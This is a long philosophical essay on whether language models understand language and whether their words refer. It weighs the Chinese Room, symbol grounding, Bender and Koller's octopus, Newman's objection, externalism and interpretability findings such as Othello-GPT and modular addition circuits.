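Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so the writing is "just so many meaningless squiggles" to him. He uses the rules to match incoming symbols, by shape alone, with symbols to hand out. People outside read his output as sensible answers to questions about a story, even though he understands none of the Chinese.

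Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't understand the story. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or, more generally, for intentionality, the property of being about something.

This argument doesn't need the third premise. The man in the room carries out every step himself, so he isn't a small part like a cog in the mill. Searle also accepts that physical things can understand. He holds that brains do so because of their causal powers, and that an artificial mind would need powers equal to a brain's.

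The best-known objection is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, those who make this reply grant that the man doesn't understand the story but hold that he is only part of a larger system, which does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

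But what is true of a process in someone's head need not be true of the person. Someone could memorise a chess program as rules for shuffling digits, without knowing that the digits stand for pieces. They could then produce winning moves while knowing nothing about chess, and the moves would be good because of how the program works. Similarly, the process the man runs could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Asking him doesn't settle the question, because he would say in English that he understands nothing, while the rules might have him claim in Chinese that he understands perfectly. Searle would dismiss the Chinese answer as more symbol shuffling, so the two sides still disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for understanding.

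### When a whole can have what its parts lack

Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. If every part of a wall is brick, the wall is brick. Likewise, if every layer of a network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so does the whole network.

The inference fails for properties that depend on how the parts are combined. For example, ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) computes the "exclusive or" of x and y, which neither ReLU term does alone.

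Carrying a relation is a property of this kind. If we swap the two rows of the memory matrix, its four numbers stay the same, but it returns Lima as the capital of Japan. So the third premise is false if "means" refers only to carrying relations.

Whether a whole can understand when its parts don't depends on what understanding is. If understanding consists in having internal states that connect in the right ways and guide behaviour, it can. If understanding requires a substance without parts, or the causal powers of a brain, language models may well lack it. But that conclusion would rest on a theory of understanding, which needs its own defence, and not on the fact that each step is arithmetic.

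The third premise would also imply that brains don't understand French, since no single neuron does. Leibniz accepted that no material machine can perceive. Searle avoids this conclusion by crediting brains with special causal powers. Anyone who believes that brains understand because of what their neurons do together has to reject the third premise.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this pattern of inference the Redescription Fallacy. Critics redescribe a model as statistical calculations, linear algebra operations or next-token predictions, and conclude that it couldn't have some cognitive capacity. But the description "matrix multiplication" fits an untrained network with random weights as well as it fits the trained GPT-2 that answered "Warsaw", so it can't settle whether the trained network has a capacity that the untrained one lacks. Answering that requires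 experiments on trained models.

"Next-token prediction" has a similar weakness, because it describes how engineers train and score a model. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, objects that users don't want just any next token, but one that helps to answer a question or finish a joke. This shows that the task is demanding, but not how a model does it.

Leibniz wrote about perception, which for him included thought, and Searle wrote about understanding. Carrying a relation is neither, so showing that vectors carry relations settles nothing about whether a network is conscious.

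### Text files are only numbers too

A common reply to "it's only numbers" is that a text file is also only numbers, and it can still carry meaning. Computers usually store "Paris" as 80, 97, 114, 105 and 115, and nobody concludes from this that the file can't be about Paris.

However, the comparison is only partly helpful, because people supply the code. They agreed that 80 would stand for P, and any other number would have worked if everyone had adopted it. The file also does nothing with its contents. It can record that Paris is the capital of France, but only a reader can use that sentence to answer a question.

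In a language model, people supply the code only at the input and output, where a table links each token to a number. Nobody assigned meanings to the vectors in between. One of them counts as the vector for Poland because of how the rest of the network responds to it, for instance by adding another vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". The network therefore holds the numbers, as a file does, and also does some of the interpreting that a file leaves to its reader. But people still read the final token as the name of a city, and whether anything inside the network refers to that city is a separate question.

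### Other sources of the intuition

The vector spaces of language models have thousands of dimensions, and room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. "Paris" can resemble "Rome" in one respect, "Lyon" in another and "Milan" in a third. People tend to picture vectors as arrows on a page or in a room, where there is space for only a few distinct directions, and this wrongly suggests that a word can have only a few kinds of neighbour.

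Arithmetic also seems the wrong kind of thing to hold meaning because we expect a system that knows what a capital is to contain a definition or a symbol labelled "capital", as a dictionary or a database does. That expectation is wrong for people as well as networks. Most of us use the word "game" correctly but would struggle to define it. We are right, though, to require that a system be able to reuse what it knows in new combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn stated this requirement precisely, and a trained network can fail to meet it.

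The relations also seem unreal because nobody wrote them into the model, but training extracts them from regularities in text that people wrote. People do supply the names for what researchers find, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that explanations of a model's internal features rest on categories, relationships and labels that humans bring to them. These choices mattered in the Othello research, where linear probes failed for "black" and "white" but succeeded for "mine" and "yours". Still, moving the hidden state along the "mine" direction changed the network's predicted moves, and it would have done so whatever the researchers had called that direction.

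### How researchers' opinions divided in 2022

In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 researchers who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

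Respondents were asked whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed at least weakly, close to the 49% that respondents predicted on average. Agreement was higher in the United States (61%) than in Europe (31%), and higher among men (58%) than among women (37%). Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association, which may have raised overall agreement.

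The statement uses the word "could", so agreeing with it didn't require believing that the models of 2022 understood language. The survey also didn't define "understand" and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should.

Agreement rose to 67% when the statement was about models that also learn from images or other data. These models use the same kind of arithmetic, so respondents who accepted this statement but not the one about text can't have thought that arithmetic rules out understanding. They presumably doubted that a model could gain understanding from text alone.

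### From mechanisms to kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the fullest attempt to base claims about a model's understanding on its internal workings. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

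| Kind | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Michael Jordan and basketball, or the discs on an Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A network that learned to add on a circle |

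The last example is a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues, separate from their Othello study. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap round at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

By then it represented each number as an angle, with 113 steps to a full turn. It stored the cosine and sine of each angle and combined them using the rule

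cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The right-hand side needs only multiplication and subtraction. Adding the angles also handles the wrapping, because 126 steps round the circle end at the same point as 13.

The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. On a single circle, 13 scores 1 but 14 scores 0.998, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart. A circle that turned 28 times as fast would give 14 a score of about 0.01, but would give 17 a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

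The phrase "just statistics" describes this kind of case badly. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Unlike such a table, the network could work out sums that nobody had entered. But it could do nothing else, so even if it grasped a principle, it had no other knowledge to connect that principle to.

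An anonymous reviewer raised a harder objection with Beckmann and Queloz. One can identify jet streams in a climate model's output, yet nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Likewise, being able to read the board from Othello-GPT need not mean that it understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. First, linear probes can recover the board, so the information is easy to extract. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other and roughly reproduce the grid. Third, changing the represented board changes the model's moves.

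They concede that some grid structure also appears in probes trained on random projections of the moves, and they didn't test whether the network uses the grid. A climate model would arguably pass similar tests anyway. It stores wind speeds on a grid of the globe, and changing the winds in a jet stream changes its forecast. The replies show that Othello-GPT has an orderly representation of the board and uses it, but someone who thinks understanding takes more than this can say that neither system has shown it.

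Beckmann and Queloz also concede that language models are a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working in parallel. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model combined an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. In logic puzzles, researchers found a mechanism that handles the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are can override it. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and a model may have a sound mechanism even when it answers wrongly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that interpretability research has given only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

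### Do we need the word "understanding"?

In a sequel, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) answer those who would describe models only in mathematical terms. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. "Matrix multiplication" describes good and bad diagnoses equally well. A score of 95% on a medical test doesn't settle the matter, because the model may have relied on shortcuts that fail in this case. Its record on similar cases would help, but she can't tell which cases are similar without knowing the disease, which is what she is trying to find out. She therefore has to ask whether the model's answer depends on the real causes and symptoms. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this question brings back the concept of understanding "in all but name".

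The argument shows that we have to distinguish between kinds of arithmetic, but not that the difference has to be understanding in the full sense. A critic can say that a model reliably tracks the causes of a disease and still hold, with Searle, that its states aren't about the disease.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands to the extent that it contains sound mechanisms that operate reliably when relevant and control its output. They illustrate this with an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name one more symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer through features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt did not mention. When they suppressed those features, the top answer became decreased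 appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The model had therefore gone from the symptoms to the disease, and from there to a further symptom. Queloz and Beckmann hold that such a finding can justify trusting the model with this type of diagnosis in this type of case, but that broader trust requires a more general mechanism.

A model's mechanism can also differ from what researchers expect. To find the month eight months after June, Llama 3.1 8B computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. The circles in this mechanism have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. This complicates the earlier finding that a closely related model counts on a circle of months or days, although a model may use both methods. In GPT-2, twenty searches for the mechanism behind a single task found several that each performed the task but had little in common.

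Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal mechanisms alone can reveal mental states. They discuss claims about beliefs, desires and intentions, but their reasons apply to understanding as well. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting what experts widely believe. It also can't distinguish a model believing a sentence from merely accepting it for present purposes, because that difference depends on how the model responds when the stakes or the evidence change. They propose combining mechanistic tools with tests of behaviour across many settings.

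Queloz and Beckmann would answer that past behaviour can't guarantee success in a new case without some knowledge of what produced it. But the best mechanistic evidence already includes behaviour, since suppressing the pre-eclampsia features was informative only because the answer changed. Research on how models represent truth shows why the range of tests matters. According to Friedman and Duede, a classifier that seemed to detect truth from hidden states had been trained only on affirmative sentences, and it failed on negated ones. Researchers had looked for a single truth direction, and later work found two. The first tracks truth in general, and the second also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

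## Whether structure among vectors is enough for reference

A language model's vector for Paris is related in regular ways to its vectors for France, Rome and Lyon, but all four vectors are lists of numbers. Someone could accept every finding about parallelograms, matrices and directions and still object that the vectors only reflect how words relate to one another and aren't about anything.

This objection separates two parts of meaning. Inferential meaning consists of a word's links to other words, such as the link between "car" and "vehicle" that lets us conclude from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. Reference is the link between a word and the thing it stands for, such as the link between "Paris" and the city. Inferential meaning doesn't seem to require reference. From "every glorp is a drint" and "no drint is wet", anyone can infer that no glorp is wet without knowing what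 a glorp is.

Researchers call the connection to the world "grounding", but they also use the word for other connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five uses in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing the word stands for |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | Other words |
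| Communicative | A conversation partner's understanding of the word |
| Epistemic | Entries in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding answers the objection, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. For example, linking "dog" to a stored image of a dog does not explain what makes the image about dogs.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, instead of borrowing it from the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unknown characters. This would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language, though cryptologists have managed something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the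 world. For someone with no first language, Harnad thought it would be impossible. His argument has three premises:

1. A purely symbolic system has only symbols and rules for combining them by their shape.
2. Such rules lead from symbols only to other symbols.
3. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if something connects it to what it stands for.

It follows that the symbols in such a system have only the meaning that people give them.

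Harnad aimed this argument at symbolic programs. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as part of the solution. A network could learn which features of the images on a retina distinguish horses from mules, and the name "horse" could be attached to those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" were connected to the world in this way, a person or machine could learn "zebra" from a description.

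A network that learns only from text has no sensory contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its vectors are less arbitrary than ordinary symbols, since patterns in language shape them, but they point out that training still relates vectors only to other vectors. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates this objection for systems whose representations are statistically linked to one another but not to things in the world.

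### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a related argument about learning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent. One pair might contain "Open the window!" and a speaker's wish that someone open a particular window. The argument runs as follows:

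1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation can't learn which pairs belong to it.

Therefore a language model can't learn meaning from its training data.

In their illustration, two English speakers are alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only offer stock praise, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help her.

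Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" This part of the argument is less convincing now. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly, so they changed the story to allow that the islanders never notice the switch. The remaining question is whether the octopus's messages would still lack a meaning of their own if it passed every test.

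Two further thought experiments test the third premise. In one, a model reads all the valid Java code on GitHub and must then run a program. Bender and Koller concede that such code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with their correct outputs, and they count these as partial grounding. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate collection of photos, with nothing to show which words go with which photos. It must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller's point is that both tests are patently unfair.

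But the third premise isn't true in general. Someone who breaks a simple letter cipher never sees a coded letter next to its solution. They know which letters are common in English, find which are common in the coded text, and match the two patterns. They need to have seen both English and the coded text, but not in pairs. The same method might work for the model with text and photos, but it is less clear how it could help one that has only text.

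Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their own conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language.

### Matching a pattern to the world

The structural reply to both arguments is that a rich enough pattern of relations can match only one part of the world. Suppose a model's vectors for three towns lie 1.5, 2 and 3 units apart, and an unlabelled map shows three dots 3, 4 and 6 centimetres apart. Of the six ways to pair the towns with the dots, only one makes every distance on the map twice the corresponding distance between vectors. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this second-order similarity, meaning that the distances between the vectors resemble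 the distances between the towns even though the vectors themselves do not resemble the towns.

Early evidence came from place names. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of several language models to predict the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that every model did better than chance and that larger models did better than smaller ones. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick showed models small grids made of text characters, with a few examples of how words such as "left" or "north" matched positions. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, applied the words correctly to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole layout. After seeing the numerical codes for some colours, it also did well at producing codes for others.

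These results show that the models' representations of places and colours are arranged in an orderly way, but they don't show that the arrangement alone refers to anything. The researchers trained each probe on the locations of some of the cities, and the prompts gave GPT-3 some of the colour codes. In both cases, people who already knew what the words stood for supplied the first links between the representations and the places or colours.

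Researchers who match vector spaces need fewer such links. If the word vectors of two languages form similar patterns, a few dozen known translations, such as the numerals or some loanwords, are enough to align the rest and produce a dictionary. Later methods start with no translations. One network transforms the vectors of the first language, another is trained to distinguish the results from real vectors of the second, and training continues until it can't. In 2023, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard applied such techniques to 12 language models trained only on text and 14 models trained on images. The two groups differed in design, data and task, yet their vectors were similar enough to align with very little supervision. Søgaard's 2025 paper also cites work from that year by Jha and colleagues, who found very similar arrangements in different language models. He also reports structural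 similarities with databases of facts and with brain recordings, but concedes that the earlier brain studies are weakened by poor measures of performance.

This evidence counts against Bender and Koller's photo example, because separate training on words and images can produce matching patterns. However, an image model's vectors are also representations. Søgaard therefore distinguishes weak reference, a link to a representation of the world, from strong reference, a link to the world itself, and claims the evidence supports only the weak kind.

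A match could also exist without playing any role in the model. Søgaard uses a criterion from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which a match contributes to meaning only if the system uses the matching relations and the match directly explains its success. He cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their vectors matched those for other languages or databases. This is only a correlation, and better training might improve both the match and the performance. He also cites the vector addition that Merullo and colleagues found, because it shows a model using differences between its vectors. That is a direct test, but it covers only one-to-one relations.

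### Four people at a square table

A small example shows how far a pattern can determine reference. Ann, Bob, Cem and Dee sit in that order around a square table. A model represents them as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so neighbours are about 1.41 apart and people who face each other are 2 apart. Suppose we see the four people at the table and want to work out who is who from this pattern of distances.

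There are 24 ways to assign four names to four people arranged in a square. In 8 of them, everyone has the right neighbours, because any of the four people could be Ann and either person next to her could be Bob. These 8 assignments correspond to the symmetries of the square, and the distances between the vectors don't show which one is correct. More information reduces the number of possible assignments.

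| What the model represents | Possible assignments |
|---|---|
| Four people | 24 |
| Also who sits next to whom | 8 |
| Also who sits on whose left | 4 |
| Also that only Ann wears a hat | 1 |

A larger system can have symmetries too. The distances between cities are the same on a map and on its mirror image, so distances alone don't distinguish east from west. But ordinary text contains so many facts that it probably has few exact symmetries. For example, exchanging "left" and "right" throughout a language would turn the true sentence "Most people are right-handed" into a false one.

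Near-symmetries are a more serious problem, because in practice vectors match the world only approximately. "Elm" and "beech" play almost the same role in most texts, so assigning each word to the other's tree may fit about as well as the correct assignment.

### Newman's objection

The table example assumes that we already know what "sits next to" and "wears a hat" stand for. In 1928, the mathematician M. H. A. Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's theory of perception for a similar assumption. Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

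To see why, let "Ann" stand for a spoon, "Bob" for a cup, "Cem" for a plate and "Dee" for a teapot, and let "sits next to" stand for a relation that holds between spoon and cup, cup and plate, plate and teapot, and teapot and spoon. Any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so this one exists wherever the objects are. The kitchenware then has the same structure as the people at the table. Adding the hat doesn't help, because "wears a hat" can stand for any property that only the spoon has. Any four objects would do, so "there are things with this structure" is true whenever there are at least four things.

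Removing all the symmetries therefore doesn't determine what the names refer to. The natural defence is to allow only genuine relations, such as physical distance or similarity of colour, not arbitrary lists of pairs. This rules out the teapot, but something must then connect the model's relations to distance and colour. The pattern alone can't do this, because it is the same for the spoon and the teapot.

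Søgaard gives two brief replies to Newman's objection. He argues that a match with a language model isn't trivial, because it relies on a fixed measure, the cosine. He also defines a model of the world as a graph of relations that people can interpret, and says the objection doesn't apply to such a graph. The first reply works when both sides have a fixed measure, as a language model and an image model do, because two independent patterns could easily have failed to match. It is stronger for the residual stream than for attention keys, whose cosines can change without affecting any output. But fixing the measure on the vectors doesn't determine which relation in the world it stands for. The second reply assumes that the relations are interpretable, but Newman's objection is about how they get their interpretation.

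Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion without mentioning Newman. They argue that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally consistent, so something outside the network must explain why a particular one fits our world. They still think structure contributes to grounding, together with causes and history.

### Reference through the history of words

One candidate for this outside connection is the history of the words. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases. In one, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this.

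Suppose Luke's only information about Peano is a short article that wrongly credits him with something Gödel did, and Luke repeats the claim in a message. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. His message is still about Peano, which is why it is false. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference depends on the chain of uses that leads from Luke through other speakers back to Peano, and doesn't require experience of a thing or correct beliefs about it. Philosophers call this view externalism, and it comes mainly from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

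Putnam's Twin Earth example bears on the structural reply. He imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have written the same sentences about "water". On Putnam's view, the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Two language models trained in the same way, one on each planet's texts, would have identical vectors. If the models' words refer as ours do, "water" would refer to H₂O in one model and to XYZ in the other, and no probe could reveal the difference.

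Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in training data have histories that already connect them to things, so they aren't bare forms. If a model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word "Peano" refers to him too, whatever it has learned about him. They don't claim to prove that models belong to such a community. They also separate the question of whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

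*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that language models could refer only because people's use of words to refer has left traces in text, which training turns into stable numerical relations. It adds that reference often belongs to a whole line of discussion rather than to single words.

Søgaard objects that history alone is too permissive a criterion. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same historical links as a good model. He also imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but the first has linked "door" to "slams" and the second to "Benny". Their histories give no reason to say that the first understands better. This is a good objection to externalism as a theory of understanding, but a weaker one to Mandelkern and Linzen's claim, which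 is only about reference. Luke understands much less about Peano than a logician does, yet both can refer to Peano.

### Images, action and feedback

Models such as GPT-4 also train on images, which seems to provide the connection that Harnad wanted. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photos or records of interaction, to the extent that these reveal what speakers intend. They also cite findings that infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television or radio, and that toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object but not from a person behind a screen. These findings are about children, and they don't settle whether another kind of learner could learn with less interaction.

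Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have much richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting sequences that other beings had produced through contact with the world. Harnad had similarly conceded that an image on its own doesn't mean its object, any more than the image in a camera does.

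Their own account relies on philosophical theories of how internal states come to be about things. Most of these theories combine two conditions. The state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire because it has no such function, but a brain cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents its input when it fires without an edge.

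On this view, feedback on answers could affect whether a model's states refer to the world. Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for continuing a text as its author did, even if the author was wrong. If people then reward correct answers, a continuation counts as an error when it misdescribes the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models with this further training are particularly likely to have meaningful states, though people can also reward false answers that sound right.

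Søgaard finds this hard to accept. If the original model already answered so well that training on feedback changed none of its weights, it would be identical to the resulting chatbot, yet only the chatbot would refer. If someone shared copies of both online, whether a copy referred would depend on which file it came from. Søgaard calls this absurd, but externalists already accept that identical things can differ because of their history, as a perfect forgery differs from a real banknote.

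### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept much of externalism but deny that history is enough. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models can't have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, so what she meant determines what her word stood for, even if everyone else understands it differently. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have endlessly many interpretations. For example,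 "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is using.

These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and it is enough that the first explains why she said "bat".

For the second premise, they argue that a tokenizer splits text into pieces that often don't match words, and that "bat" has the same vector in both senses. They also point out that models learn only to predict tokens, and that the same kind of network works on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network marks its data as language.

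The first two of these points apply to embeddings but not to hidden states. If the embedding of "bat" is (1, 1), attention might add (2, 0) when an earlier word is "cave" and (0, 2) when it is "pitcher", so the two senses get different vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 3). A single hidden state can also hold information about a person whose name is split into several tokens. Hernandez and colleagues could read what Miles Davis plays from the hidden state at "Davis" and change the model's answer by editing that state. An internal state can therefore explain why a model produces a particular word, which is close to how Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an unconscious intention. They could reply that the state isn't a concept of anything, but the second premise then depends on the grounding problem and gives no independent reason to deny meaning.

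Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer externalists. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that such an intention can be minimal, perhaps just a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a general intention can't settle which kind of bat someone means.

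Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever offer another externalist proposal, which doesn't rely on intentions. On their view, a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system has under that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad". If most of its information came from texts about the boxer, the model would refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. This again overlooks the hidden state, which can differ between a conversation about the boxer and one about the credit score. Their deeper objection is that many things have a main cause without representing it, and a difference between hidden states doesn't answer that.

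Internalists hold that a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning, which is most plausible for logical words. On this view, a system means "and" if it moves from two sentences to their conjunction and from the conjunction back to each of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical switch can have the same pattern. Its output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. If high voltage stands for true, the switch computes "and". If low voltage stands for true, the same switch computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. As with the people at the table, the pattern allows more than one interpretation.

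Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn from chatbots. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat", readers take it to mean the animal because only that meaning would make the answer relevant and true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

Others compare models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the meaning of a particular text, whereas a model responds only to statistics. If another community's language had the same sentences as English but entirely different meanings, a model trained on it would learn the same weights and give the same outputs. This is a strong argument against deriving reference from structure alone. Externalists can accept the argument, because they would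 expect the same outputs to refer to different things in the two communities, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.

### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and defends a sixth. The table shows how findings about vectors bear on each.

| Position | Would support it | Would count against it | Findings about vectors can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have only syntax | Correct inferences turn out to be memorised text | Relation maps work for new subjects, and edits change answers as predicted | Whether orderly use of words is a kind of meaning |
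| 2. Models have inferential meaning but no reference | Relation maps work, but word vectors match nothing outside language | Word and image vectors match with few or no labelled pairs | Whether such a match is reference |
| 3. Structure provides reference | There is one clearly best match, and the model uses the matching relations | Several matches fit equally well | What picks out the relations in the world |
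| 4. The history of words provides reference | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Whether a model belongs to a linguistic community |
| 5. Only chatbots refer, because of feedback | Feedback makes internal states track facts instead of common wording | States track facts equally well before feedback | Whether identical models can differ in reference |
| 6. Structure and history both provide reference | Structure fits some kinds of word well and others poorly | Structure adds nothing for any kind of word | How much each contributes to reference |

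Søgaard rejects the first position because models are too small to memorise most of their training data, so they have to generalise. He suspects that its defenders really hold the second and disagree only about what to call syntax. He uses the evidence on matching vector spaces to argue against the second position, and the example of identical copies to argue against the fifth. He finds it harder to choose between the third and fourth. The sixth position allows different words to refer in different ways, with colour words relying mainly on structure and proper names on history.

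This division fits the examples. Colours have a definite order of similarity that a pattern among vectors can match, while two little-known mathematicians may have almost interchangeable places in a model's vector space. But Newman's objection applies to colours too, since something has to connect the model's relations to similarity of colour. For a model trained only on text, the people who saw the colours and wrote about them would have to provide that connection. Structure could then explain how a model keeps red and orange apart, but it would take this history to explain why the words stand for colours at all.

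Measurements bear only on the second premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. If researchers found separate states for the two kinds of bat and showed that these states control what a model writes, that would remove one reason for denying that the model has intentions. The first premise is about what it takes for words to mean something, and the case for it rests on judgements about speakers like Sita.
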